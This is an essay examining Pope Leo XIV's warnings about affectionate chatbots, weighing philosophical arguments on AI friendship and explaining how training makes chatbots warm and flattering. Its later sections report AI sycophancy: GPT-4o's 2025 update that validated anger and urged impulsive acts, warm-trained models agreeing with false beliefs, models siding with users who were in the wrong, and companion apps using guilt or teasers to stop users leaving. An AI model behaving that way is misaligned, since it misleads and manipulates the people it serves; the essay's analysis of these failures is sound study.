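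He asked governments to update data protection laws and promote ethical standards. He added that policy would not be enough without daily educational work by adults who understand the risks, including how "premature, unlimited and unsupervised" digital access may affect young people's relationships. Catholic News Service's *Pope calls for greater vigilance over children's access to AI* (2025) emphasised this role for parents and teachers.

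Garcia was in the audience, but Leo did not mention chatbots or emotional attachment. He spoke of "algorithms" that influence preferences, which could just as well mean the software that selects videos for a teenager's feed. His request concerned data protection law, which governs what companies do with personal information. Preventing attachment, his aim in January, would probably instead require rules on how a chatbot behaves.

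Garcia met Leo that day. She told the Register that she held up a small picture of her son and asked Leo to remember to pray for him. She also said she was encouraged by how much attention he was giving to the issue. The Register's report does not include Leo's reply.

### Did the case influence the message?

Leo had chosen the theme of the January message by 29 September, more than six weeks before he met Garcia, so the meeting cannot have given him the subject. The Vatican's announcement of the theme did not mention affectionate chatbots, so he could have added that passage because of her. But the announcement is only a few short paragraphs long, and the omission is weak evidence that he did.

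In the message, Leo XIV does not name Setzer or Character.AI, or mention suicide. He comes closest when he writes that technology that exploits the need for relationships can have "painful consequences in the lives of individuals". He also asks the heads of online platforms to consider the common good just as they care for the well-being of their own children. These remarks fit what happened to the Garcia family, but they would also fit many other families.

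He could also have learned about the problem in other ways. In September 2025, families brought three new suits against Character.AI, and OpenAI was facing a wrongful death suit over another teenager. The settlement of Garcia's case put it back in the news on 7 January, seventeen days before he published the message, though he may well have finished the text by then.

Some writers had linked Garcia and the Pope before January. The Catholic World Report article presents her story as underscoring what Leo had written to the forum, but the reporter drew that connection. *Pope Leo Confronts AI That Lured Teen to Suicide*, in the newsletter Letters from Leo, goes further and describes her story as "a call to action" for him. That may be true, but it is the newsletter's interpretation of his motives.

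The Vatican note better explains most of the passage, because the ideas match and Leo had quoted it before. It does not explain why he chose the word "affectionate" or why he wrote about chatbots occupying people's intimate lives. Garcia's account of her son's last months would explain both, and Leo had met her ten weeks earlier. That makes her influence plausible, but only Leo, or someone who worked on the text with him, could confirm it.

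## Why does he think simulated affection harms people, and does the argument hold?

Leo XIV gives his reasons in the paragraph that follows the warning about affectionate chatbots. He doesn't mention affection there. He writes instead about technology that "exploits our need for relationships" and about what people lose when they use AI systems in place of one another. Put together with the opening of the January message, his reasoning is roughly this:

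1. People meet one another through faces and voices, and they grow as persons through those meetings.
2. A relationship requires alterity: the other person is really different from oneself, and one has to learn to deal with the difference.
3. AI systems trained to catalogue a user's thoughts give those thoughts back, so that the user lives in "a world of mirrors".
4. Someone who replaces other people with such a system therefore meets nobody different, and misses the relationships that people need in order to grow.

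The first premise comes from the start of the message, where Leo XIV writes that everyone has a calling that nobody else can fill, and that it becomes visible when they communicate with others. He only hints at growth in January, but he is more explicit in paragraph 99 of the encyclical, where he lists maturing "through relationships" among the things AI systems cannot do.

Leo writes that the damage occurs "when we substitute" AI systems for relationships, so his conclusion doesn't apply to a woman who chats with an app on the train and then has dinner with her friends. Affection presumably matters because it makes the substitution tempting. A program that showed no affection could mirror its user just as accurately, but few people would give up their friends for it.

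*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, an earlier secular paper, used a harsher word than "exploits", calling such machines parasitic because they feed on people's social nature. It argues that designers choose the machine's friendly behaviour to get a reaction from the user, and that the machine has no wish to be anyone's friend. It also concedes that some deception is useful, since people in experimental games cooperated more with programs that hid what they were.

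### In whose image?

Leo ends his sentence about mirrors by saying that everything in them is made "in our image and likeness". In Genesis, God says these words just before creating the first human beings. Leo uses the verse in its ordinary sense at the start of the message, where God creates people in *his* image. In the sentence about mirrors, "our" refers to human beings, who have taken God's place as the pattern for everything around them.

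Leo is accusing people of more than vanity. Earlier in the message he writes that God wanted human beings as his "interlocutors", so in the biblical account God creates beings who can answer him. A person surrounded by mirrors takes the creator's position but has no one to answer them. Readers can see why that is a problem even if they regard Genesis as a story.

Leo also expects damage to the "social, cultural and political fabric of society", but he doesn't explain how one person's withdrawal would cause it. His earlier remarks on social media suggest an answer. There he blames algorithms for shutting people into bubbles of "easy consensus and easy outrage" and weakening their ability to listen. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that reflects a single user would shut that person into a bubble alone.

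The philosopher Valerie Tiberius makes a similar case without the theology. According to Open Forum's *Artificially yours…*, a review of her book, she values the "friction" between friends, who are often frustrating and so give us practice in tolerance and compassion. If chatbots replaced friends, people would get less of that practice. Leo's Italian verb for what we must learn to do with others, *confrontarci*, implies some of this friction, because it suggests facing someone and exchanging views. The official English has only "relate". Tiberius's prediction is plausible, but only if chatbots replace friends on a large scale, and most people also have relatives, colleagues and neighbours to be tolerant of.

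One Catholic columnist thinks the replacement has begun. Brennan (2026), in *AI 'partners' are perfect. That's not what God intended for us*, describes students in Los Angeles who brought AI partners on their laptops to a professor's office hours. The women's companions were handsome and attentive, and the men's were compliant. The story reached Brennan from the professor through a barber and then a friend, so it is poor evidence of a trend. But it illustrates the mirrors well, because each student had apparently chosen a partner to match their own preferences.

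### If users know it is a machine

Most people who confide in a chatbot know what it is, so it seems odd to say that it deceives them. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube comments about AI companionship, quotes a commenter who argues that the bond is real because it "invokes feelings within us", and that this can happen "despite knowing it’s a digital being".

This knowledge may be less steady than the commenter suggests. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) found that users often swung between treating the AI as a partner and as "just a machine". One woman's relationship with ChatGPT went from acquaintance to friendship to romance, then back to friendship after a technical failure. She had no settled view of what she was dealing with, though that isn't quite the same as holding a false belief.

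Robotics researchers have debated this for years as the "deception objection". *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* summarises the two sides. One holds that displays of emotion with no emotion behind them expose users to manipulation or gradually damage their ability to read other people. The other sees no deception as long as the displays suit the context and the design gives users a correct idea of what the machine can do. Even on the second view, a chatbot that greets its user with "I missed you" is hard to defend, because a language model does nothing between one message and the next.

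In paragraph 100 of the encyclical, Leo fears that people may lose "the very desire to form genuine human connections". This is a better argument than the one he made in January because it does not depend on mistaken belief. People who know that a chatbot is not a person could still lose that desire. But this is a prediction about behaviour and could turn out to be false.

In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, the philosopher Grace Helton (2026) argues that something is wrong even if that never happens. She focuses on people who attempt real friendship with a chatbot, which she calls pseudo-friendship. They may know that the chatbot does not care about them and still constantly experience the relationship as mutual. She argues that their attempt always fails because a chatbot cannot be a friend, and that obstructing a capacity as valuable as the one for friendship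 is bad in itself. She compares it to a stranger who keeps stepping in front of you on the pavement, which is bad even if you eventually get home.

Luke Roelofs, commenting on her post, replied that blocking a walker is wrong because it thwarts what the walker is trying to do. If I tie my own legs together for a comedy act, nobody has wronged me. Someone who knowingly talks to a chatbot as if to a friend, and feels less lonely, has likewise got what they wanted. The objection seems right for users who know they are pretending, but not for those who hope for friendship. Roelofs still suspects that something degrades, and suggests looking for it in the "erosion or atrophy of skills". Leo has a similar worry in paragraph 100, but about people losing the wish for human company rather than the skills for it.

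### Does a chatbot have to be a mirror?

Developers can build chatbots that contradict their users, for example by pointing out a flaw in a business plan. Because chatbots learn from the writing of millions of strangers, they can also tell people things that would never have occurred to them. "Mirror" is a poor description of a chatbot that does these things.

Leo's wording allows for this. In the Vatican's Italian original, he writes of systems trained to catalogue our thoughts "and therefore" (*e quindi*) to build mirrors around us. The mirrors therefore result from how the systems are trained, and a company could train its system differently. Researchers have measured how much current chatbots flatter their users, and the third premise depends on the strength of those measurements.

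Friends are separate from us partly because they can disagree with us, and partly because they have lives of their own. In Wisdom of Crowds' *your friend is not your friend*, a critic of the Friend necklace, a wearable AI companion, writes of being glad that human friends have enough going on that they are not always free. The critic says the necklace would be "ubiquitous, cloying, ever-present, demanding", and objects above all to a friend who "cannot possibly be distinct from you". This helps explain why Leo couples affection with constant availability, since someone who is always free has nothing else to do. A developer could program a chatbot to be unavailable at times, but that would only simulate having other things to do.

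According to *The Psychological Implications of Companion Robots*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls a social robot a "quasi-other", meaning that users treat it as someone, for instance by saying "she" instead of "it", whatever it may be in itself. For Leo, it would still need experiences and a body to be fully other, and he writes in paragraph 99 that AI systems have neither.

He therefore has two separate arguments, and refuting one does not refute the other. The argument about mirrors depends on a chatbot's design, so it would not apply to a blunt chatbot that contradicted its user. The argument about experience would still apply to that chatbot, because it could disagree with its user and feel nothing. If some future system did have feelings, its makers could still train it to flatter people, and the argument about mirrors would apply to it.

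### Can a chatbot be a friend?

Leo writes that there can be no relationship or friendship without accepting otherness. Philosophers who discuss artificial friends have mostly argued about a different requirement, that friends care about each other. Prvulovich (2025) observes in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* that accounts of friendship vary greatly, but nearly all require some mutuality.

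Helton sets out one version in an earlier post, *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (2026). She argues that two parties are friends only if each cares about the other for the other's sake, and this care disposes each to act for the other's good. A chatbot can comfort someone, but on her view it doesn't care about them, because it lacks consciousness, passions and values. The friendship also fails from the human side, because a chatbot has no "sake" of its own for anyone to act for. People can look after it only as they look after a car, by keeping it in working order, and a car needs to run well only because people want it to.

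This all assumes that chatbots have no interests of their own, and a commenter asked Helton what justified the assumption. Another commenter replied that it is safer not to credit a system with desires when we can explain its behaviour without them. Helton agreed and added that the human visual system also learns and predicts in complicated ways, though we do not think it wants anything.

Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, require much less of a friendship. They define it as a relationship in which most interactions are rewarding and both parties have positive intentions towards each other. Neither party needs to have any particular feelings. They point out that philosophers have concentrated on Aristotle's highest kind of friendship, in which good people love each other's character, and that hardly any real friendships meet this standard. Two children who like playing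 together, for example, are friends without meeting it. Munn and Weijers think a chatbot can be programmed to have good intentions, and that we could be surer of its intentions than of another person's.

Danaher (2019) goes further in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, arguing that robots can plausibly meet even Aristotle's high standard for friendship. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* takes a middle position, arguing that friendship comes in degrees and that people can already have some of it with a social robot. Tiberius also takes a middle position. She writes in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* that chatbots cannot be ideal friends because they cannot care about us, but that plenty of human friendships also fall short of the ideal and are still useful or fun.

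Munn and Weijers's definition is broad enough to include most human friendships, which counts in its favour. Their claim about programming is weaker. Developers train a large language model and then examine how it behaves, rather than writing good intentions into it line by line. Leo notes in paragraph 98 that even the people who design these systems have "only a limited understanding of their actual functioning". Munn and Weijers also take it as a good sign that people keep paying for Replika, but people also keep paying for things that harm them, such as cigarettes.

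Their definition may even support Leo's argument. They rule out the con artist who befriends a victim in order to exploit them, however pleasant the victim finds it. A company does something similar when it makes its chatbot gush so that lonely customers will renew their subscriptions, even though the chatbot itself doesn't intend to exploit anyone. In Italian, Leo objects to chatbots that are *made* excessively affectionate, so the definition might rule out those chatbots but not others.

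### Comfort for lonely people

A person with nobody to talk to may be better off with a chatbot than with nothing. Leo accepts something like this in paragraph 100, where he says these systems can be "genuinely helpful", but he sees the most risk where people lack real bonds.

Leo's worry about chatbots replacing people makes more sense as one about future relationships, because those who have nobody have no relationships to replace now and stand to gain the most comfort. A lonely student who finds a chatbot good enough may never join the choir where she would have met her friends. But it is hard to see what an old man loses by using one if he cannot leave his bed and his friends are dead, so Leo's argument is not a reason to take the chatbot away from him.

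Philosophers on both sides come close to Leo's position here. Helton allows that relief from loneliness may be valuable enough to outweigh the harm she describes. Munn and Weijers, who defend artificial friends, consider them valuable to the degree that they are rewarding and "do not replace or deter more valuable relationships", a condition Leo shares. The remaining disagreement is about how often artificial friends replace these relationships, which is a question for loneliness studies rather than philosophy.

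The encyclical is milder on this point than the January message, in which Leo wanted regulation to protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots and made no exception for anyone. If a chatbot can help a lonely person, some attachment may be part of the help.

### Novels, dogs and prayer

People have always had relationships that go mostly one way. Readers grieve for fictional characters, owners talk to their dogs, and believers pray to a God who does not audibly reply. If Leo does not object to these, he needs to explain how a chatbot is different.

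The novel is the easiest case because, although a reader's love for Anna Karenina is one-sided, the book does not change to suit the reader. Anna dies even if everyone wants her to live. The character also comes from an author whose mind is quite unlike the reader's. Fiction can be a good way to meet someone different, and readers lose that when a chatbot rewrites the story on request.

Munn and Weijers use dogs, and friendships between people with and without severe intellectual disabilities, to show that friendship can survive great inequality. These examples refute the view that friends must be equals, but they don't refute Leo's argument. A dog has wants of its own, such as staying out in the rain when its owner calls it in, so it doesn't simply mirror its owner.

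Prayer is a harder case for the argument. Leo would reply that prayer goes both ways, since in the January message God speaks first and human beings answer. For a believer, God is also as different from oneself as anyone could be. But this reply works only for believers. To an atheist, prayer looks like confiding in an imagined listener who is loving and always available, which is close to Leo's description of the chatbot. The nineteenth-century philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach reversed the same verse of Genesis, arguing that man had made God in his own image. An atheist who accepts the argument about mirrors has some reason to apply it to prayer too, although prayer differs from a chatbot in that no company adjusts the replies to keep people coming back.

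### What if a chatbot could feel?

Everything Leo writes about simulated affection assumes that no real affection lies behind it. He says so outright in paragraph 99, and adds that AI systems "do not understand what they produce". Critics complained that he ignored opposing arguments, according to Santa Clara University's *Do You Think You Understand AI Consciousness*.

Leo doesn't give arguments for his own side either. Joshua Hochschild, a philosopher who broadly agrees with him, lists three he could have used in the National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* (2026). The first is the doctrine that God creates each human soul directly. Gervasini's *DePaul University conference on Pope Leo draws conversation about AI, human dignity* reports that the Jesuit Philip Larrey had argued this way shortly before the encyclical appeared, saying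 that machines have no soul because only God can create one. Hochschild's second argument is the view, which goes back to Aristotle, that a human being is a single whole of body and soul whose mind can grasp universal ideas. The third is an appeal to common sense, since nobody thinks that a camera sees colours. Hochschild doubts that this appeal would still persuade people in the technology industry, where many find it equally sensible to think that the right physical patterns produce a mind.

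The disagreement was visible at the launch of the encyclical on 25 May. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of its models, said his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he did not know what this meant. A state could functionally mirror fear, steering a system's behaviour as fear steers ours, without anyone being afraid.

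Leo writes in paragraph 98 that the internal representations and processes of these systems "remain, at present, unknown". It is strange that, one paragraph later, he states without qualification what the systems lack. In *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, Robert Long (2026), who works on AI consciousness and is not a Catholic, also points to paragraph 233, where Leo extends the denial to every computational system, "however sophisticated", and so to machines that nobody has yet built.

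Catholic belief does not require this much confidence. Long describes *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* by Brian Cutter, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university. Cutter assumes that humans have immaterial souls and that people will one day build AI with general, human-like intelligence. If so, he argues, we should give at least a middling probability to some future systems having souls. His first argument is that if intelligent aliens behaved much as we do, we could not reasonably rule out that they had souls just because their bodies were made of something else. His second is that God, or a law of nature, may give a soul to any physical system that is fit to work with one. A human body seems to be fit because of how it functions, and a machine might function in the same way. If Cutter is right, the doctrine that only God creates souls doesn't settle the matter,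 because God could choose to create one for a machine.

VandenHombergh (2026), in *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship*, argues that we should not befriend a chatbot even if it really cared about us. It would want our friendship only because we had built it to. To care as a friend does, it must be able to want something else, but its makers would have ensured, for our benefit, that it never did. He compares this to a Juliet whose family raises her from infancy to love Romeo, with heroic stories and flattering portraits. Her love is sincere, but a Romeo who knows this and marries her anyway is exploiting her. Parents and teachers also shape children's wishes, but they are supposed to do it for the children's own good.

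VandenHombergh's argument cannot show that chatbots harm people, because in his example the machine is the one harmed. But he and Leo object on similar grounds, that a friend who could never have wanted anything else is not quite another person with a will of their own, even if the affection is real.

Leo's argument about current chatbots doesn't depend on the certainty of paragraph 99. A company that trains a chatbot to tell customers it loves them doesn't know that this is true. Training it to say so anyway is careless at best, whoever turns out to be right about consciousness.

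### Which parts depend on religion?

Leo gives religious reasons from the first page of the January message, but a reader who rejects them can often reach the same conclusion by other reasoning.

| Claim | Religious support | Secular support |
|---|---|---|
| Faces and voices deserve special care | God gave them to us and left a reflection of his love in them | People recognise and respond to one another through them |
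| People need others unlike themselves | God made human beings for conversation with him and with one another | Difficult friends teach tolerance, and friends with their own lives can choose us |
| AI systems have no inner life | Only God creates souls (Larrey's reason; Leo gives none) | We can explain their behaviour without it, though philosophers disagree |
| Replacing people with AI is a loss | It cuts people off from the relationships in which their calling appears | They may lose friends, social skills or the wish for company |
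| People understand their own humanity only through Christ | God became human in Christ | None |

Some authors combine secular and religious arguments. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) argues that friends must be moral agents, able to act intentionally and answer for what they do, and that generative AI is no more a moral agent than a pen or a knife. It also appeals to the belief that God created human beings in his image. The conclusion about friendship would stand without that belief if one accepts the other premises.

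The philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, argues that this is generally so. He agrees with Leo that human beings are special, and thinks the theology is one attempt to express something that was there before it. We give people names rather than numbers, read each other's "infinitely mobile faces" from one second to the next, and treat dead bodies with solemnity. He writes that a dead human being is a powerful presence, while a robot that has stopped working is "a piece of rubbish".

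Not everyone treats robots that way. In 2015 a Buddhist temple in Japan held a ceremony for Aibo robot dogs that were about to be dismantled, according to *Are friends electric?*, a review of research on human relationships with robots. We can respond to machines in much the same way as we respond to one another, and affectionate chatbots encourage us to. If human beings are special because of how we respond to one another, Harcourt would have to explain why responding to machines that way is mistaken. Leo has less trouble here, since he believes that God made people sacred and that nobody's feelings about a robot can change that.

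Leo XIV relies on religion much more heavily in his address of 22 May than he did in January. He blames the harm done by chatbots on "an eclipse of the sense of what it means to be human", and says that people can recover that sense only by contemplating Christ. He adds that truly preserving anyone's face and voice must involve an encounter with Christ. A secular reader cannot accept these claims about Christ. In January he asked for school lessons in how AI works and how it affects its users, which any state school could give, but in May he said that digital literacy must also include "an education in the truth about God".

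## How do chatbots come to seem affectionate?

In the Italian original, Leo XIV objects to chatbots *made* excessively affectionate. Most of that affection comes from how developers train the model, and the rest comes from the app around it. Developers rarely write the affectionate lines themselves.

### From human writing to a companion

A language model learns from human writing that includes love letters, condolences and forum posts as well as manuals, so it can produce a convincing condolence. Before further training, it will produce an insult just as easily if one fits the preceding text.

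Developers then narrow the range. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. It then collects the model's answers to many prompts, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. If users prefer friendly answers to curt ones, later versions can become friendlier without anyone at the company deciding how friendly they should be.

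Giving a chatbot a persona is more deliberate. Developers can train the model on sample conversations written in a particular manner, or they can begin every chat with a hidden instruction such as "You are a devoted friend called Nico."

For a chatbot to seem to know its user, the app has to save facts from earlier chats and add them to the text from which the model generates its reply. Speech software can read the reply aloud, with pauses and changes of pitch that make the words sound emotional. The chatbot can reply at any hour because it runs on a server. To send messages the user didn't ask for, the app also has to trigger the model, perhaps at a set hour or after a few days of silence, and send the result to the user's phone.

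Suppose Marta tells a chatbot at one in the morning that her sister has forgotten her birthday again and that she has decided to stop speaking to her. A neutral assistant might answer, "That sounds hurtful, especially if it has happened before. You could tell her so before you decide. Would you like help with a message?" A companion app might answer in a soft voice, "Oh Marta, I'm so sorry. After all you did for her wedding! You're right to cut her off. I'll always be here for you." At eight that morning, the app might message her, "Thinking of you. Did you sleep?"

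| In the companion's version | What produces it |
|---|---|
| "Oh Marta, I'm so sorry" | Condolences in the original training text, which later training or the persona makes more likely |
| "After all you did for her wedding!" | Memory of an earlier chat |
| "You're right to cut her off" | Training on approval, if users have rewarded agreement |
| "I'll always be here for you" | The persona of a devoted friend |
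| The soft voice | Speech software |
| "Thinking of you. Did you sleep?" | A trigger in the app, with memory of the late-night chat |

The neutral assistant also replies kindly, and just as promptly at one in the morning.

### Why training on approval encourages flattery

The companion's most harmful line is probably "You're right to cut her off", which is sycophantic rather than affectionate. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* links it to the people who rate answers during training. A model can earn high ratings by exploiting the raters' quirks without giving better answers.

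Training can make a chatbot more flattering if users' ratings carry enough weight. For example, a model might be able to give a user either a frank answer or a flattering one. The frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for good advice and 4 in users' ratings, while the flattering one scores 5 and 9. If advice counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If advice and ratings count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, and training will make answers like it more common.

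These numbers are invented, but OpenAI gave much the same explanation for a real failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory feature made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally does so.

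A few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". But the model did well on the standard tests, none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reaction. Users' approval had already distorted the training, and it then misled the people checking the result.

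By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed GPT‑4o's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-4o was still known for pleasing people after OpenAI withdrew the update, and some users had grown attached to it. OpenAI removed the model when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying subscribers after strong protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

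In the same announcement, on 29 January 2026, the company said it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called this a "calculated breach of trust". More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, according to Small (2026) in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, and one woman told the BBC that she had wept over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. Others tried to build replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Developers can still use the model in their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

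OpenAI justified the removal by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure may make the attachment look rarer than it was. If it covers all users, it includes the many non-paying users who could no longer select the model. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI also had other reasons to be wary of GPT-4o. Small notes that the company faced several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned the model.

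People who miss GPT-4o may have valued a warm manner that was less blatantly flattering than the version OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which was in use for only a few days. The grief is also not limited to ChatGPT. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved after an update changed the companion's personality.

### Can a chatbot be warm and accurate?

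A friendly tone might be harmless if it didn't change the advice. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether it does. *Nature* published their revised paper in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

Researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from 1,617 real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one more warmly without changing the content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten responses. Then they compared each warm model with its original on questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

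The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Their error rates were 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points higher, with an average increase of 7.43, while the original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a remark that the user was sad, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat gets sympathy, followed by "You're right, the Earth is flat!" The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is a poor guide to the average effect.

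To check whether any retraining would have made the models less accurate, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on cold, blunt rewrites of the same responses. Those models stayed about as accurate as before or improved. Apart from one small model that did worse on one test, the warm models nearly matched the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

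The reason warmer models are less accurate is uncertain. They may have picked it up from people, who often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone to be kind. The people who rate answers may also reward a warm reply even when a colder one is more correct. Commercial developers may have better methods than the fairly simple training in this experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer, but they don't know whether that would solve the problem. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives a medical example where such disagreement would be useful. Most models correctly dismiss the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warmer model may treat it as an interesting idea.

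### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

Personal disputes such as Marta's quarrel with her sister have no correct answer to check a chatbot's reply against, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared chatbots' replies with people's. Between March and August 2025 they put thousands of personal questions and statements to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a version of Claude. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to the final paper in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

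The most telling test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The 47% figure excludes replies that took no clear side, as does the rate for general advice questions. The exclusion matters a great deal for the advice questions, because the typical model took a clear side on only 885 of 3,027. The results therefore show how models tend to judge users when they take a side, but not how often they take one in ordinary use.

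The researchers then tested how approval affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who received approval rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

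The second chatbot's instructions were to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so its criticism may account for part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, not whether they later made up with anyone.

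An experiment that varied tone and agreement separately produced the most awkward result for Leo's argument. Whether a chatbot's reply agreed with participants affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but whether it was warm and informal or machine-like made no measurable difference. A cold chatbot that always takes its user's side could therefore do the same harm as a warm one, and it would fit Leo's image of a mirror better than his word "affectionate". But Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models for warmth also makes them agree more, so the two may often occur together in products.

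### When users say goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a companion chatbot before they close the app, as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), reports farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat records. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. The researchers then examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye.

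The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Only the apps' replies were real, although the abstract describes the 1,200 farewells as real. Two of the researchers classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for or ignored the goodbye.

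| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one.

De Freitas and colleagues tested such replies by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. Those who read "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. "I exist solely for you" kept people for 42 seconds. Curiosity explained much of the response to the "one more thing" message, while other replies made people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain the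 longer stays. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

An extra minute does little harm, and these people had only just started using the chatbot. A later experiment had a more worrying result. Possessive and needy replies made people more inclined to give up the app, but the "one more thing" message did not, so a company that wanted to keep people online would have little commercial reason to avoid that message.

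### Profit, training and what users ask for

Leo writes of technology that "exploits our need for relationships", which suggests that someone does this on purpose. For companion apps, the affection is deliberate, since it is what they sell. De Freitas and colleagues quote Replika's slogan, "The AI companion who cares", and note that the apps earn money from subscriptions, extra features or advertising, so longer use can mean more income. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that such apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. They also acknowledge thousands of positive reviews, in which users praise the apps for never judging them and for being constantly available, which is half of Leo's complaint.

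It is harder to show that anyone designed the manipulative farewells. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they come from developers' instructions or emerge from training. Some may also come from users. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users create millions of characters on Character.AI. A user may have deliberately written a possessive boyfriend who won't let anyone leave. The companies still decide whether to allow such characters, and Flourish shows that an app can do without manipulative farewells.

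There is a stronger case that general assistants seem affectionate as a by-product. OpenAI withdrew an update within days even though its trial users liked it, which a company that cared only about keeping people online would probably not have done. But OpenAI chose to train on users' ratings, and it has since explained publicly how that can go wrong, so developers who make the same mistake now can't say it was unforeseeable.

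Users share some of the responsibility. Caddy (2026), in *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, met people who enjoy the flattery, including one who recognised it as sycophantic but said that it gives them "dopamine hits". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because paying subscribers asked for it, so profit and demand both favoured the decision. Removing the profit motive would not remove the demand. This doesn't make Leo's criticism unfair, because a business can exploit a need by giving people exactly what they ask for.

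The companies say openly that they want their chatbots to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues quote OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines, which call for "empathetic" and "engaging" models, and a 2024 Anthropic statement about models having a "warm relationship" with users. After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model over problems with its personality, even if trial users like it. It also acknowledged that its research on "emotional reliance" was not yet part of its pre-release checks.

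By January 2026 OpenAI was putting more emphasis on choice. It wrote that users could pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and that it wanted to treat "adults like adults". In the same announcement it promised fewer "preachy responses", which could mean less needless moralising or less of the disagreement that Marta needs.

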